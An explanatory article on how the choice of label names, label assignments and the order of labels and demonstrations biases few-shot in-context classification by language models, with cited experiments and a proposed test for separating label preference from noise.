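# Label names and label assignments in few-shot prompts: how they bias a language model's predictions, and whether averaging over relabellings helps

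## Label names and label assignments in a few-shot prompt

A large language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In-context learning uses these predictions to do a task from examples. The prompt contains a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, then a new input with its label left blank, and the model fills the blank without any change to its weights. Somebody can therefore sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones with a four-line prompt and no training run. The two demonstrations below come from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues; the first line is an addition.

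```
Labels: Positive (favourable), Negative (unfavourable).
Review: Subpar acting.     Label: Negative
Review: Beautiful film.    Label: Positive
Review: Amazing.           Label:
```

A class is a category, here favourable or unfavourable reviews, regardless of what it is called. A label name is the word, letter or number that stands for a class in the prompt, and the label assignment specifies which name stands for which class. The prompt writer chooses both, and these choices can change the model's answer for the same review.

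### Reading the prediction

At the blank, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and most of these tokens are irrelevant. The classifier picks out the label names and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose Positive has 0.45, Negative has 0.15, and the remaining 0.40 lies scattered over everything else. After rescaling, Positive has 0.75 and Negative 0.25, so the prediction is "favourable". For K label names, each a single token, Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, write the rule as

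```
p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

where z_k is the model's raw score, or logit, for the name of class k. The class with the largest p_k wins.

With two label names a single number holds the same information. The label log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

```
log-odds = log( P(Positive) / P(Negative) ) = z_Positive - z_Negative
```

In the example, this number is log(0.45/0.15), about 1.1. The prediction is Positive when the number is above zero and Negative when it is below. The second equality is exact because the probabilities' shared denominator cancels, so one pass of the network over the prompt is enough to compute the number, as Guo and Yuan (2026) point out in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. With more than two classes, there is one such number for each pair of names.

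A label preference, a model's tendency to favour one name whatever the input, appears in the log-odds as a shift of the zero point. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with the string "N/A", which gives no reason to choose either class, yet GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, a log-odds of about +0.48. For one sentiment prompt, they also found that the best threshold for choosing Positive was a probability of 0.68 rather than 0.5. At that threshold the classifier was right 94% of the time, so the model had ranked the reviews quite well.

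Some label words take up several tokens. Guo and Yuan found "toxic" split into "to" and "xic", and a program that checks only the first token can misread a correct answer when this happens. Some commercial services return text without probabilities, so an engineer can see whether the predicted class changes, but not how close it came to changing.

### Four changes to the same prompt

The sample prompt allows four alterations that are easy to confuse.

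| Change | List of labels | Label of "Subpar acting." | Label of "Beautiful film." | Right answer for "Amazing." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Positive (favourable), Negative (unfavourable) | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Other label names | A (favourable), B (unfavourable) | B | A | A |
| Another label assignment | B (favourable), A (unfavourable) | A | B | B |
| Another order in the list | B (unfavourable), A (favourable) | B | A | A |
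| Another order of the demonstrations | A (favourable), B (unfavourable) | B, now second | A, now first | A |

The last three rows start from the version with A and B because swapping Positive and Negative would make the demonstrations contradict the ordinary meaning of the words, which would add a separate difficulty.

A careful reader would sort the reviews the same way under any of these prompts. The last three changes leave the information in the prompt unchanged, but new label names can alter it. "Positive" gives the model information about the task that "A" does not, so a change in accuracy after renaming the labels may reflect lost information rather than a fault. Names can also do harm themselves. Guo and Yuan kept the same pool of film-review demonstrations and changed only the label words, using pairs such as fast/slow and kind/cruel. They found that with some pairs the model gave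 the same answer whatever the review.

A reliable classifier's predictions should not depend on the label names or on which class each name is assigned to, because these choices are arbitrary. If a firm uses a model to count its unfavourable reviews, and the count changes depending on whether "unfavourable" is labelled A or B, then the count partly reflects the choice of label and not just the reviews.

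Ignoring a change means something slightly different for each kind of change. When only the order of the list or of the demonstrations changes, the label names keep their meaning, so the probabilities should stay the same. Relabelling changes the label assignment throughout the prompt and then translates the answer back to the original classes. If A meant "favourable" and now means "unfavourable", and B the reverse, the probability on A should move to B and the probability on B to A, with nothing else altered. This property is called equivariance to relabelling. For two classes, it means that the log-odds of A over B keeps its size and changes its sign. Suppose a lukewarm review has log-odds of +0.9 under the first assignment and +0.1 under the second, where equivariance requires −0.9. The model answers A both times, which means "favourable" the first time and "unfavourable" the second.

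Current models still fail this test on a fair share of inputs. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models from seven providers 25 demonstrations and asked them to sort 200 sentences from film reviews into five grades. In one run, the numbers 1 to 5 went from very negative to very positive. The other run reversed the scale in both the list and the demonstrations. After translation back to the original classes, between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the predictions differed between the two runs. Reordering the demonstrations changed between 10% and 33%, though this range is not quite comparable because it counts a sentence if any of several orders changes its prediction.

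The evidence here on the order of the label list alone is older. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 test of ChatGPT by Yiwei Wang and colleagues, who found that the model's answers depended on the order in which the prompt listed the labels, and that it clearly favoured labels near the top.

The five-grade experiment changed the classes' positions in the list as well as their names. The numbers stayed in place while the descriptions moved, so "very positive" went from the name 5 to the name 1 and also from last place to first. No design that uses a list can avoid this kind of problem, because each entry links a name, a class and a position, and any swap between two entries changes two of the three pairings. Swapping the names changes the name–class and name–position pairings. Swapping the descriptions changes the name–class and class–position pairings. Swapping whole entries keeps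 each name with its class but changes the position of both. A prompt without a list, where label names occur only in the demonstrations, avoids this problem, but relabelling still changes which name is nearest the end.

### Moving answer options in multiple-choice questions

Much of the research on letter preferences uses multiple-choice questions, where the effects of letter and position are hardest to separate. The usual experiment keeps the letters A to D in order and reorders the answer options, so every option that moves gets both a new letter and a new position.

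The effect is well established. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer to the same letter on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an open model, rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the answers were at A and fell to 41.2% when they were at D. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. Neither result can separate a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward the first option because, as Ok and colleagues note, the two are indistinguishable when options rotate under fixed letters.

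Several groups have tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that B could appear at any position, and removed them in another. They measured how often the model succeeded when each letter held the correct answer, then took the standard deviation across letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the bias and that position had an irregular effect. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports a similar shuffling test, but the results varied too much to rule out an effect of position.

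Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the cleanest design in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They ran each question twice, without demonstrations, and reversed something the second time. What they reversed differed across three settings, which match the three ways of disturbing a list. The figures are the percentage of science questions from the ARC dataset on which the two answers differed.

| Reversed in the second run | What changes for each option | PaLM 2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 |
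|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | Its letter | 5.0 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| Letters and options together | Its position | 14.4 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| Options only, under fixed letters | Its letter and position | 14.6 | 15.7 | 17.9 |

Across six benchmarks, position mattered more than the letter in 17 of 18 comparisons for these three models. For the two larger versions of Llama 2, the letter mattered more in 9 of 12, by small margins. All of these models are old now, but a recent result agrees with the table. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes tests on legal questions in which the models saw only the answer options. The bias was mainly towards a position, and the label symbols had a secondary effect. New symbols strengthened or weakened Claude Sonnet's bias towards the last position.

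This may contradict Zheng and colleagues less than it seems to, because they measured a net lean over a whole benchmark, while Wei and colleagues counted changed answers. Changes in different directions on different questions cancel out in the net lean, but each one still adds to the count. Ok and colleagues make the general point that frequent changes need not produce a lean. Position could therefore change many answers in no consistent direction while the letters cause most of the lean. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the models also differed.

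Another reason for caution in applying the multiple-choice results to a classifier is that the letters are used differently. The letter C means something new in each multiple-choice question, but in a few-shot classifier it stands for one class throughout, and every demonstration repeats that pairing. Demonstrations also introduce biases of their own. LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely without demonstrations and too often with five. The multiple-choice results make it very likely that letters bias a classifier's predictions too, but they don't show how large that bias would be or how much of it would come from the letter rather than its position.

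### Early findings, 2021 and 2022

The first systematic work on these effects was done on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were far less stable than current models. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled film reviews in every possible order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%. In a prompt with only two demonstrations, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

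Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. Majority label bias favours the label name that occurs most often among the demonstrations. Recency bias favours the label name near the end, and it could outweigh majority label bias. When three favourable reviews were followed by one unfavourable one, nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative. Common token bias favours words that were frequent in the training text. On a balanced set of 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". All three biases mostly shift the output, and they proposed estimating the shift with a content-free input and dividing it out.

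The third bias has held up least well as a general explanation. Guo and Yuan looked at newer models with eight to nine billion parameters. In 14 cases, the model gave nearly the same label for every input and one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. The model favoured the more frequent word in 7 of them.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed that a good order of demonstrations for one model can't be relied on for another. An order that gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next smaller one. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings of the 24 possible orders had a correlation of 0.05. With most of the failing prompts, the model predicted one label far too often, which links demonstration order to label preference. Correcting the output probabilities raised accuracy but left much of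 the variation between orders, so a constant shift in those probabilities cannot fully explain the problem.

The effect has since shrunk but not disappeared. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, on open models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 Nano. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when a set was reordered, only slightly less than the 2.25 points when it was replaced with another set, even though the choice of examples gets most of the attention.

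Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in the demonstrations have to be right. When they drew the labels at random, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points across 12 combinations of model and prompting method on 26 datasets. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered performance by another 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, as in the film-review prompt. The models seemed to learn from the demonstrations which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format the answer, but rather little about which input went with which label.

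This does not show that relabelling is harmless, because random labels destroy the connection between input and label, while relabelling keeps it intact under new names that the model has to follow. Min and colleagues also gave every demonstration a wrong label, which in a two-class task swaps the two names, and scored the answers by the original meanings. In classification, MetaICL, a model with extra training in in-context learning, kept 92% of the benefit of correct demonstrations, while GPT-J lost nearly 10%. In a test of relabelling, MetaICL's high score would count as a failure, because the model kept using the words in their ordinary sense after the prompt had given them the opposite one.

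## Choosing the label names

The label names alone can decide whether a few-shot classifier works. Guo and Yuan tested 20 pairs of English words on five open models with eight or nine billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base generate text from left to right, like most language models. LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base are diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Each prompt contained only demonstrations and then the query, with no instructions or list of labels. Each demonstration was a sentence followed by "Answer:" and a label word.

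The demonstrations were alternating (PNPN), grouped (PPNN), in blocks of three (PPPNNN) or shuffled, where P is a demonstration of the first class and N is one of the second. With an even number of demonstrations, both classes appeared equally often, so majority label bias could not explain a preference for one label. The main tests used 4 to 30 demonstrations, with 200 queries, half from each class, for every combination of model, word pair, arrangement and number of demonstrations.

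Ten of the 20 label pairs are antonyms used with the same film-review demonstrations as positive/negative, so if strong/weak works and wet/dry fails, the words must be the reason. Some of the other pairs, such as safe/unsafe, are used with different sentences, so comparing them with these ten mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the task.

The table gives the percentage of queries that each model answered with the first word of the pair when given eight alternating demonstrations. The correct percentage is 50.

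| Label names | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| positive/negative | 89 | 50 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| kind/cruel | 100 | 48 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| rich/poor | 100 | 48 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| easy/hard | 97 | 96 | 47 | 60 | 52 |
| strong/weak | 49 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 48 |

Guo and Yuan use "collapse" to mean that a model gives the same label to nearly every query. With circle/square, the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 tests, across all arrangements and numbers of demonstrations. Strong/weak was the only pair that worked in all five models. Meaning does not seem to explain this, since critics call films poor as well as strong or weak, yet rich/poor failed in three models.

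The result for positive/negative is more worrying, because most people would choose these names for film reviews. With them, iLLaDA's accuracy was between 87% and 96% in all 51 of its tests. The other four models leaned towards "positive" at every number of alternating demonstrations. Their accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, except for Qwen3.5, which reached 78% at best.

A model that gives every review the same label can score the same as one that guesses at random. On a test with 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, a model that always answers "positive" scores 50%, and random guessing scores about the same. Somebody who sees only the score may conclude that the task is too hard and look for a larger model, when a different pair of label names might have been enough. Counting the answers distinguishes the two cases, because the first model gives one label 200 times and the second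 gives each label about 100 times. The failure is even harder to notice on an unbalanced test, because a model that always answers "positive" scores 80% if 80% of the reviews are favourable.

These failure rates may not hold for the strongest current models. The models tested here are small, two of the five had no instruction tuning after pretraining (three, counting Qwen3.5), and the prompts never explained the task. But small open models are common in cheap classifiers, and prompts that don't explain the task are common in research.

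### Where the preference comes from

Guo and Yuan tested whether the preference existed without demonstrations by giving the model only the query and "Answer:" and reading the label log-odds at the blank. With demonstrations, 45 of the 100 combinations of model and word pair collapsed. In 33 of those 45, the model had already favoured the same word without demonstrations, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Among the 29 cases where the initial preference was larger than 1 in log-odds, which makes one word at least 2.7 times as probable as the other, the favoured word matched in 24. Removing the query as well gave a similar result, with matches in 28 of 37 cases.

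Word frequency predicted the direction of the model's preference between label names no better than chance, so a prompt writer has to measure that preference in the model itself.

The initial preference also does not reliably predict whether a model will collapse. Without demonstrations, LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA gave "positive" similar probabilities (0.77 and 0.70), but with demonstrations LLaDA-Base collapsed while iLLaDA classified well. Demonstrations can also reverse the preference. Without them, iLLaDA gave "safe" a probability of 0.61, but it answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 tests with four or more demonstrations.

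All this evidence is correlational, and the 45 cases are not independent, since the models share word pairs and LLaDA-Instruct was trained from LLaDA-Base. The link was also weaker in a test with four label names, where the word the model favoured without demonstrations was the one it collapsed to in 33% of cases, against 25% by chance.

### What the order of the demonstrations can change

Reordering the demonstrations did not remove the strongest preferences. All five models still favoured "circle" in every arrangement, as iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 did "unsafe". When the preference was weaker, the order could determine which label a model favoured. LLaDA-Instruct answered "cat" to 82–100% of queries when the demonstrations alternated between classes, but to only 0–17% when the same demonstrations were grouped by class. With ancient/modern, three models collapsed to "ancient" under the alternating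 order, and all five collapsed to "modern" under the grouped one.

No single order of demonstrations gave the least bias in every model. Grouping the demonstrations made the bias worse on average in LLaDA-Base, iLLaDA and Qwen3.5, and slightly milder in the other two models. Adding demonstrations didn't reliably reduce the bias either. On safe/unsafe, Llama-3's predictions slowly became more balanced, but those of iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 stayed as unbalanced as before.

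Some models also swung between labels as the number of alternating demonstrations went from even to odd. An odd number ends the prompt on the first class and gives that class one extra demonstration, so recency bias and majority label bias should both favour it, but these models moved away from it. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three other models of three to four billion parameters label sentences, and found about two dozen attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that work against the most recent label. If such heads overcorrect, the model will avoid the last label, which could explain the swings that Guo and Yuan saw. Nobody has tested this.

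### Task words and arbitrary names

Words taken from the task are usually the best starting point. Guo and Yuan extended their experiment to news articles on four topics and counted a model as collapsed when it gave the same name in at least 70% of its answers. With 12 or more demonstrations, five models collapsed in 12 of 75 tests when the names were world, sports, business and technology, and in 219 of 300 when the names were unrelated to the topics, such as four colours or four animals. North, south, east and west did worst, with the three LLaDA-family models collapsing to "west" in all 45 tests. Two further models, both versions of a diffusion model called Dream, produced none of the four names.

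Choosing label names that fit the task closely did not reliably prevent collapse. In the LLaDA-family models, the near-synonyms global, games, commerce and research collapsed in 22 of 45 tests, compared with 9 for the ordinary topic names and 12 for the looser set war, victory, profit and discovery. Collapse did not become steadily worse as the words moved further from the task, contrary to what Guo and Yuan had expected.

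Gao and Gao compared kinds of label names more directly. Their prompts had twelve demonstrations of a simple distinction, such as animals against food or English against Spanish, and only the two label words changed between versions. They measured the margin, the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one. The table shows the average margin for four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family.

| Label names | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
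|---|---|---|---|---|
| foo/bar | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| zorp/quil | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.57 | 1.88 |
| The task's own words | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, a margin of 5.40 corresponds to odds of about 220 to 1 for the right answer, and a margin of 1.62 to about 5 to 1. Gao and Gao also swapped the task words between the classes, and from this estimated that the words' meaning contributed about 2.5 of the 5.40 and the demonstrations about 2.9. The demonstrations contributed only 1.6 when the labels were foo and bar, so meaningful names seem to make the demonstrations more effective.

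This can coexist with the collapse on positive/negative because a constant lean towards one name raises the margin on queries from one class and lowers it by the same amount on queries from the other, so it largely cancels in an average over both. A pair of names can therefore help a model tell the classes apart and still push most of its answers towards one name. Guo and Yuan's data fit this reading, since subtracting a constant from the log-odds restored accuracy in most of the collapsed cases.

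Label names that describe the classes lose their advantage as demonstrations accumulate, at least with two classes. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) used an open model from Mistral to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the names benign and illicit worked best. With 32 or more, 0/1 and A/B did as well or slightly better. In a harder task with 13 classes, the abstract names remained worse. A plausible reason is that a name like "gambling" already conveys much of what belongs in the class, while the model must learn what thirteen arbitrary symbols mean from the prompt.

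Older work has similar findings. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020), which trained models on a few examples instead of relying on the prompt alone, reports that great/terrible beat good/bad, which in turn beat cat/dog. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (2023) compared six kinds of label words, including number words, synonyms, random words and meaningless special tokens, and found that the words from the original annotation did best.

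### Letters, numbers and invented words

Letters are short and look neutral, but a model needs some ability to learn from the prompt to use them as labels. In *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, performed near chance on film reviews labelled A and B. LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% with eight demonstrations per class.

Changing letters to numbers does not remove the preference. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images. One model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, favoured A whether the letters ran forwards or backwards, and favoured 1 when the labels were numbers in either order. Accuracy also dropped markedly with numbers. The model may favour A and 1 because each comes first in a familiar sequence, but the experiment cannot show this.

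Invented words avoid the associations of alphabet letters, but they can have their own. Researchers often use foo and bar because they mean nothing in English, but programmers have long used them together as placeholder names, so the pair probably appears many times in a model's training data. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* with two models that classify images. They gave each model one labelled image and one unlabelled image, then measured the probability it assigned to the other label, which had not yet appeared in the prompt. With foo and bar, this probability was 48.9% for Ministral 3 (8B) and 23.3% for Qwen 3.5 (9B). With Rud and Baz, it was 0.0% for both models, and classification also improved.

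The test shows that the models knew the two words as a pair, but not that they preferred one of them. For text, the margins that Gao and Gao measured don't clearly favor either pair of names, since zorp/quil did better than foo/bar in the two smaller models and worse in the 8-billion-parameter model. An engineer who wants meaningless names has good reason to avoid foo and bar, but that change alone is unlikely to help much.

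The demonstrations should include every label name, whatever the names are. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models descriptions of dogs and cats with labels drawn from five nonsense words. Four models placed between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog", even when the query plainly described a dog. In another test, where all eight demonstrations had the same label, accuracy on the missing class was at most 12% across six models. The models appear to treat the words in the label position as the complete list of possible answers, so they may never predict a class that has no demonstration.

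Many organisations already have names for their classes, often codes or abbreviations. These are risky as labels, even for models trained to accept labels in the user's own words. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) reports that training a small classifier on several wordings of each label made it more accurate with unfamiliar ordinary and borrowed words, but not with abbreviations or opaque codes. It is simpler to use plain words in the prompt and translate the model's answers into codes afterwards.

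In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) removed the distinct label names from multiple-choice questions. They put a dash before every option and asked the model to write out its chosen answer, which a second program matched to the options. They tested this on questions made of random words, where chance accuracy is 25%. When the correct answers in the demonstrations were all moved to one letter, some models scored above 95% in the ordinary format by picking up the pattern. Using dashes and full answers lowered every model's median score by 12.5 to 52 percentage points, although some models still scored around 50%.

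We can apply part of this idea to classification by having the model write a description of the class instead of a letter. The description, which may be several tokens long, then serves as the label name.

### Names of unequal length

A language model assigns a probability to a long name one token at a time, and the probability of the whole name is the product:

```
P(name) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × ... × P(last token given the rest)
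```

A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most one, so an extra token can lower the product but never raise it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) showed the effect with Llama 3.1 (8B). When sorting Yahoo questions by topic without demonstrations, the model chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

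The usual remedy for a name of n tokens is to take the nth root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This creates a new problem, because the later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. After "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly certain, which raises the mean whatever the question is about.

An invented example shows how the adjustment can change the winner. Suppose "Health" has a probability of 0.10, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. The product of those three is about 0.043, so "Health" wins. The adjustment takes the cube root of that product, which is about 0.35, so "Business & Finance" wins instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found this second bias in the same Yahoo task, where the adjustment spread the predictions more evenly over short and long names but made the model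 choose "Business & Finance" too often.

A classifier that reads only the first token of each name cannot tell "very positive" from "very negative", because both start with the same token. Long names are hard to avoid when there are many classes. In Banking77, a set of customer questions with 77 classes such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", the average name takes about 3.5 tokens.

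With only a few classes, the simplest solution is to choose one-token names. But equal length removes only the preference caused by differing token counts. Guo and Yuan built three more pairs whose two words had equal numbers of tokens in each of the five models. With new/old, four of the models still collapsed to "old".

### Screening candidate names

Because the preference depends on the model, a prompt writer has to test candidate names on the model they will use. Before collecting any data, the writer can run each name through the model's tokenizer, exactly as it will appear in the prompt, and favour names that have the same number of tokens but different first tokens. Measuring the log-odds without demonstrations takes almost as little effort. These log-odds predict which label the predictions will collapse to better than whether they will collapse, so a lean toward one name is a reason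 for caution but not enough to reject the pair.

The more informative test runs the finished prompt on a balanced set of inputs and measures the log-odds of the first name against the second. With a good pair of names, the average log-odds differ clearly between the classes and lie on opposite sides of zero. Suppose one pair averages +4.0 on favourable reviews and +2.5 on unfavourable ones. The averages differ, but the model will give nearly all the reviews the first name. Another pair, with averages of +1.2 and −0.9, separates the classes by a little more, and the model will predict both names.

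Guo and Yuan suggest treating a pair of names as suspect when the average log-odds over all inputs is above 3 or below −3 (odds of about 20 to 1). In 1,502 comparisons, 92.5% of the cases flagged by this rule had collapsed, but the rule caught 84.7% of all collapses, so it is wise to count the model's written answers as well. Counting is also the only option when a service does not return probabilities. With 200 inputs, a share of answers near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slight lean. The test should use at least two orders of the demonstrations, because a pair that looks balanced in one order can collapse in another.

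The same measurements can also be used to find better names. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Separability-Driven Samples and Multiple Class-Related Words Selection for Advancing In-Context Learning*, looked for words whose raw scores differ most between inputs of different classes. On 200 film reviews, the model LLaMA2-7B separated the classes more clearly with "bad" than with the official name "negative". Their method also improved accuracy on a set of questions by replacing "location" with "state" and "entity" with "animal". Trusting the scores alone is risky, however. A river is a location but not a state, so the new label could easily mislead a person who later reads the prompt, or a model that follows the label's meaning more closely.

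Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, test how much a classifier relies on its label names by replacing every name with a code such as L001 and leaving the written definitions unchanged. They then compare each class's F1 score with names and with codes. F1 combines the share of predictions of a class that are right with the share of the class's members that the model finds. If a class does better under its code, the ordinary meaning of its name may conflict with the definition. If it does worse, the model was getting information from the name, which is desirable only if that information matches what the class is supposed to contain. Tai and Li treat a difference as a reason to review the name, but not as conclusive evidence.

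If many names are tried on a small set of examples, a pair will eventually look good by luck, so the final choice needs to be tested on fresh inputs. It needs to be tested again when the model or the template changes. LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA failed on almost entirely different antonym pairs, and in an earlier version of Guo and Yuan's prompt, a single space after "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias.

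## Testing whether the shift is a systematic preference or noise

If a classifier that uses A for favourable and B for unfavourable answers A for 130 of 200 reviews, it may prefer the letter A, or most of the reviews may read as favourable. Swapping the labels would leave most answers at A in the first case and move most of them to B in the second. The imbalance could also be due to chance, since many models answer differently when they receive the same prompt twice. The following test covers all three possibilities.

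1. Take a few hundred inputs, equally many from each class, and fix everything in the prompt except the label assignment.
2. Run every input under K assignments in which each of the K classes bears each name once. Two classes need two runs. Change the names in the list of labels and in every demonstration.
3. Translate each answer back to its class. The flip rate is the share of inputs that do not get the same class in every run.
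4. Among the inputs that flipped, find the share of answers that went to each name. The skew is the standard deviation of these shares, and it is zero when the names are equally common.
5. Repeat one of the assignments, with identical prompts, until it has K runs of its own. The share of inputs whose class changes between these runs is the noise floor.

With two classes this takes three runs, because both comparisons use the first run. Answers that contain no valid label need to be counted separately. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) could not score 35 of the 1,140 answers (3%) that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to ordinary exam questions, a share as large as some of the effects such a test is meant to detect.

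### Equal flip rates, different skews

Suppose two models each label 200 reviews twice (the counts are invented). In the first run A means "favourable" and B means "unfavourable", and in the second run the meanings are swapped.

| Answers in the two runs | Class after translation | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | favourable both times | 80 | 80 |
| B, then A | unfavourable both times | 80 | 80 |
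| A both times | favourable, then unfavourable | 20 | 38 |
| B both times | unfavourable, then favourable | 20 | 2 |
| Flip rate | | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A among flipped inputs | | 50% | 95% |
| Skew | | 0 | 0.45 |

Both models change the class of 40 reviews, but only Model Y favours a letter. A split as uneven as 38 to 2 would almost never happen by chance. A split of 26 to 14 would be much weaker evidence, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

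The coin is the right comparison because noise alone favours neither letter. Suppose a model without a label preference classifies a certain review as favourable with probability p. It answers A twice if it chooses "favourable" in the first run and "unfavourable" in the second, which has probability p(1 − p). It answers B twice if it chooses them in the opposite order, which is equally likely. A clear skew towards one letter is therefore evidence of a preference, even if the noise hasn't been measured.

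Model X's flips are harder to interpret. They may be noise, but the model may also favour A on some reviews and B on others, or it may sometimes keep using the letters with their original meanings after the reassignment. The noise floor helps to distinguish noise from the other two explanations.

Hanna and Feng gave Llama-3.1-8B exam questions with the answer options in every rotation and found that reasoning before answering removed most of the model's preference for particular letters but barely changed how often its answers flipped. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four letters fell from 5.6 percentage points when it answered directly to 0.8 when it reasoned first. The flip rate went from 54.7% to 53.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

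Another of their results shows why each label name has to be the correct answer equally often. In one method the models scored every answer option separately, without seeing any letters. GPT-4.1 mini still did worse on questions whose correct answer was D (77.4%, against 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters). This was because options such as "all of the above" make no sense in isolation, and in 37 of the 41 questions where such an option was correct, it was at D. Without those 41 questions, accuracy at D rose to 82.6%.

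### Measuring the noise floor

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle the same prompt then always gives the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that some answers changed after the server restarted or when the same requests arrived in a different order. The changes were concentrated where the top two tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

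The noise can be small compared with the effect. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), reshuffling the order in which a small Qwen model received its questions changed at most 4.2% of its choices, while swapping the answer options changed 38% to 73% of choices in the same group of models. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports a similar result in text classification for Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to a supplied list of candidates. Reordering the list of labels changed Jev's answer in 20% of comparisons on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, while repeating the request changed it in 1 of 60. The reordering figure comes from only 30 inputs.

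In other models the noise is large enough to change a conclusion. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, asked seven models to grade texts, first with 5 as the best grade and then with 1 as the best. On a set of news summaries, reversing the scale changed 19.2% of Gemma-4-31B's grades and 18.1% of GPT-5.4's. A second run with the same scale changed 2.3% of Gemma's grades and 13.8% of GPT-5.4's. The reversal therefore added about 17 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two models would have looked equally sensitive without the second run. All runs were at temperature zero.

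The number of repeat runs has to match the number of relabelled runs, because each extra run is another chance for a prediction to change. Ok and colleagues gave three closed models exam questions in four orders. One of them, gpt-6-luna, had a flip rate of 34.2%. Two runs in different orders disagreed on 21.0% of the questions, but two runs in the same order disagreed on 16.8%. For gpt-6.1-sol, the two rates were 1.6% and 1.7%, so reordering added no measurable disagreement.

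Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, sent each of 1,700 exam questions eight times in one order and eight times in varying orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its choice on 51.1% of the questions when the order varied and on 46.3% when it stayed fixed. Across six general-purpose language models, varying the order raised the share of questions with changed choices by only 2 to 7 percentage points. For two versions of Jev, it raised that share by about 26 points, although Jev was more consistent than the other models when the order stayed fixed. Low noise on repeated prompts therefore does not predict how a model will react to a relabelling.

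### Ten frontier models on a reversed scale

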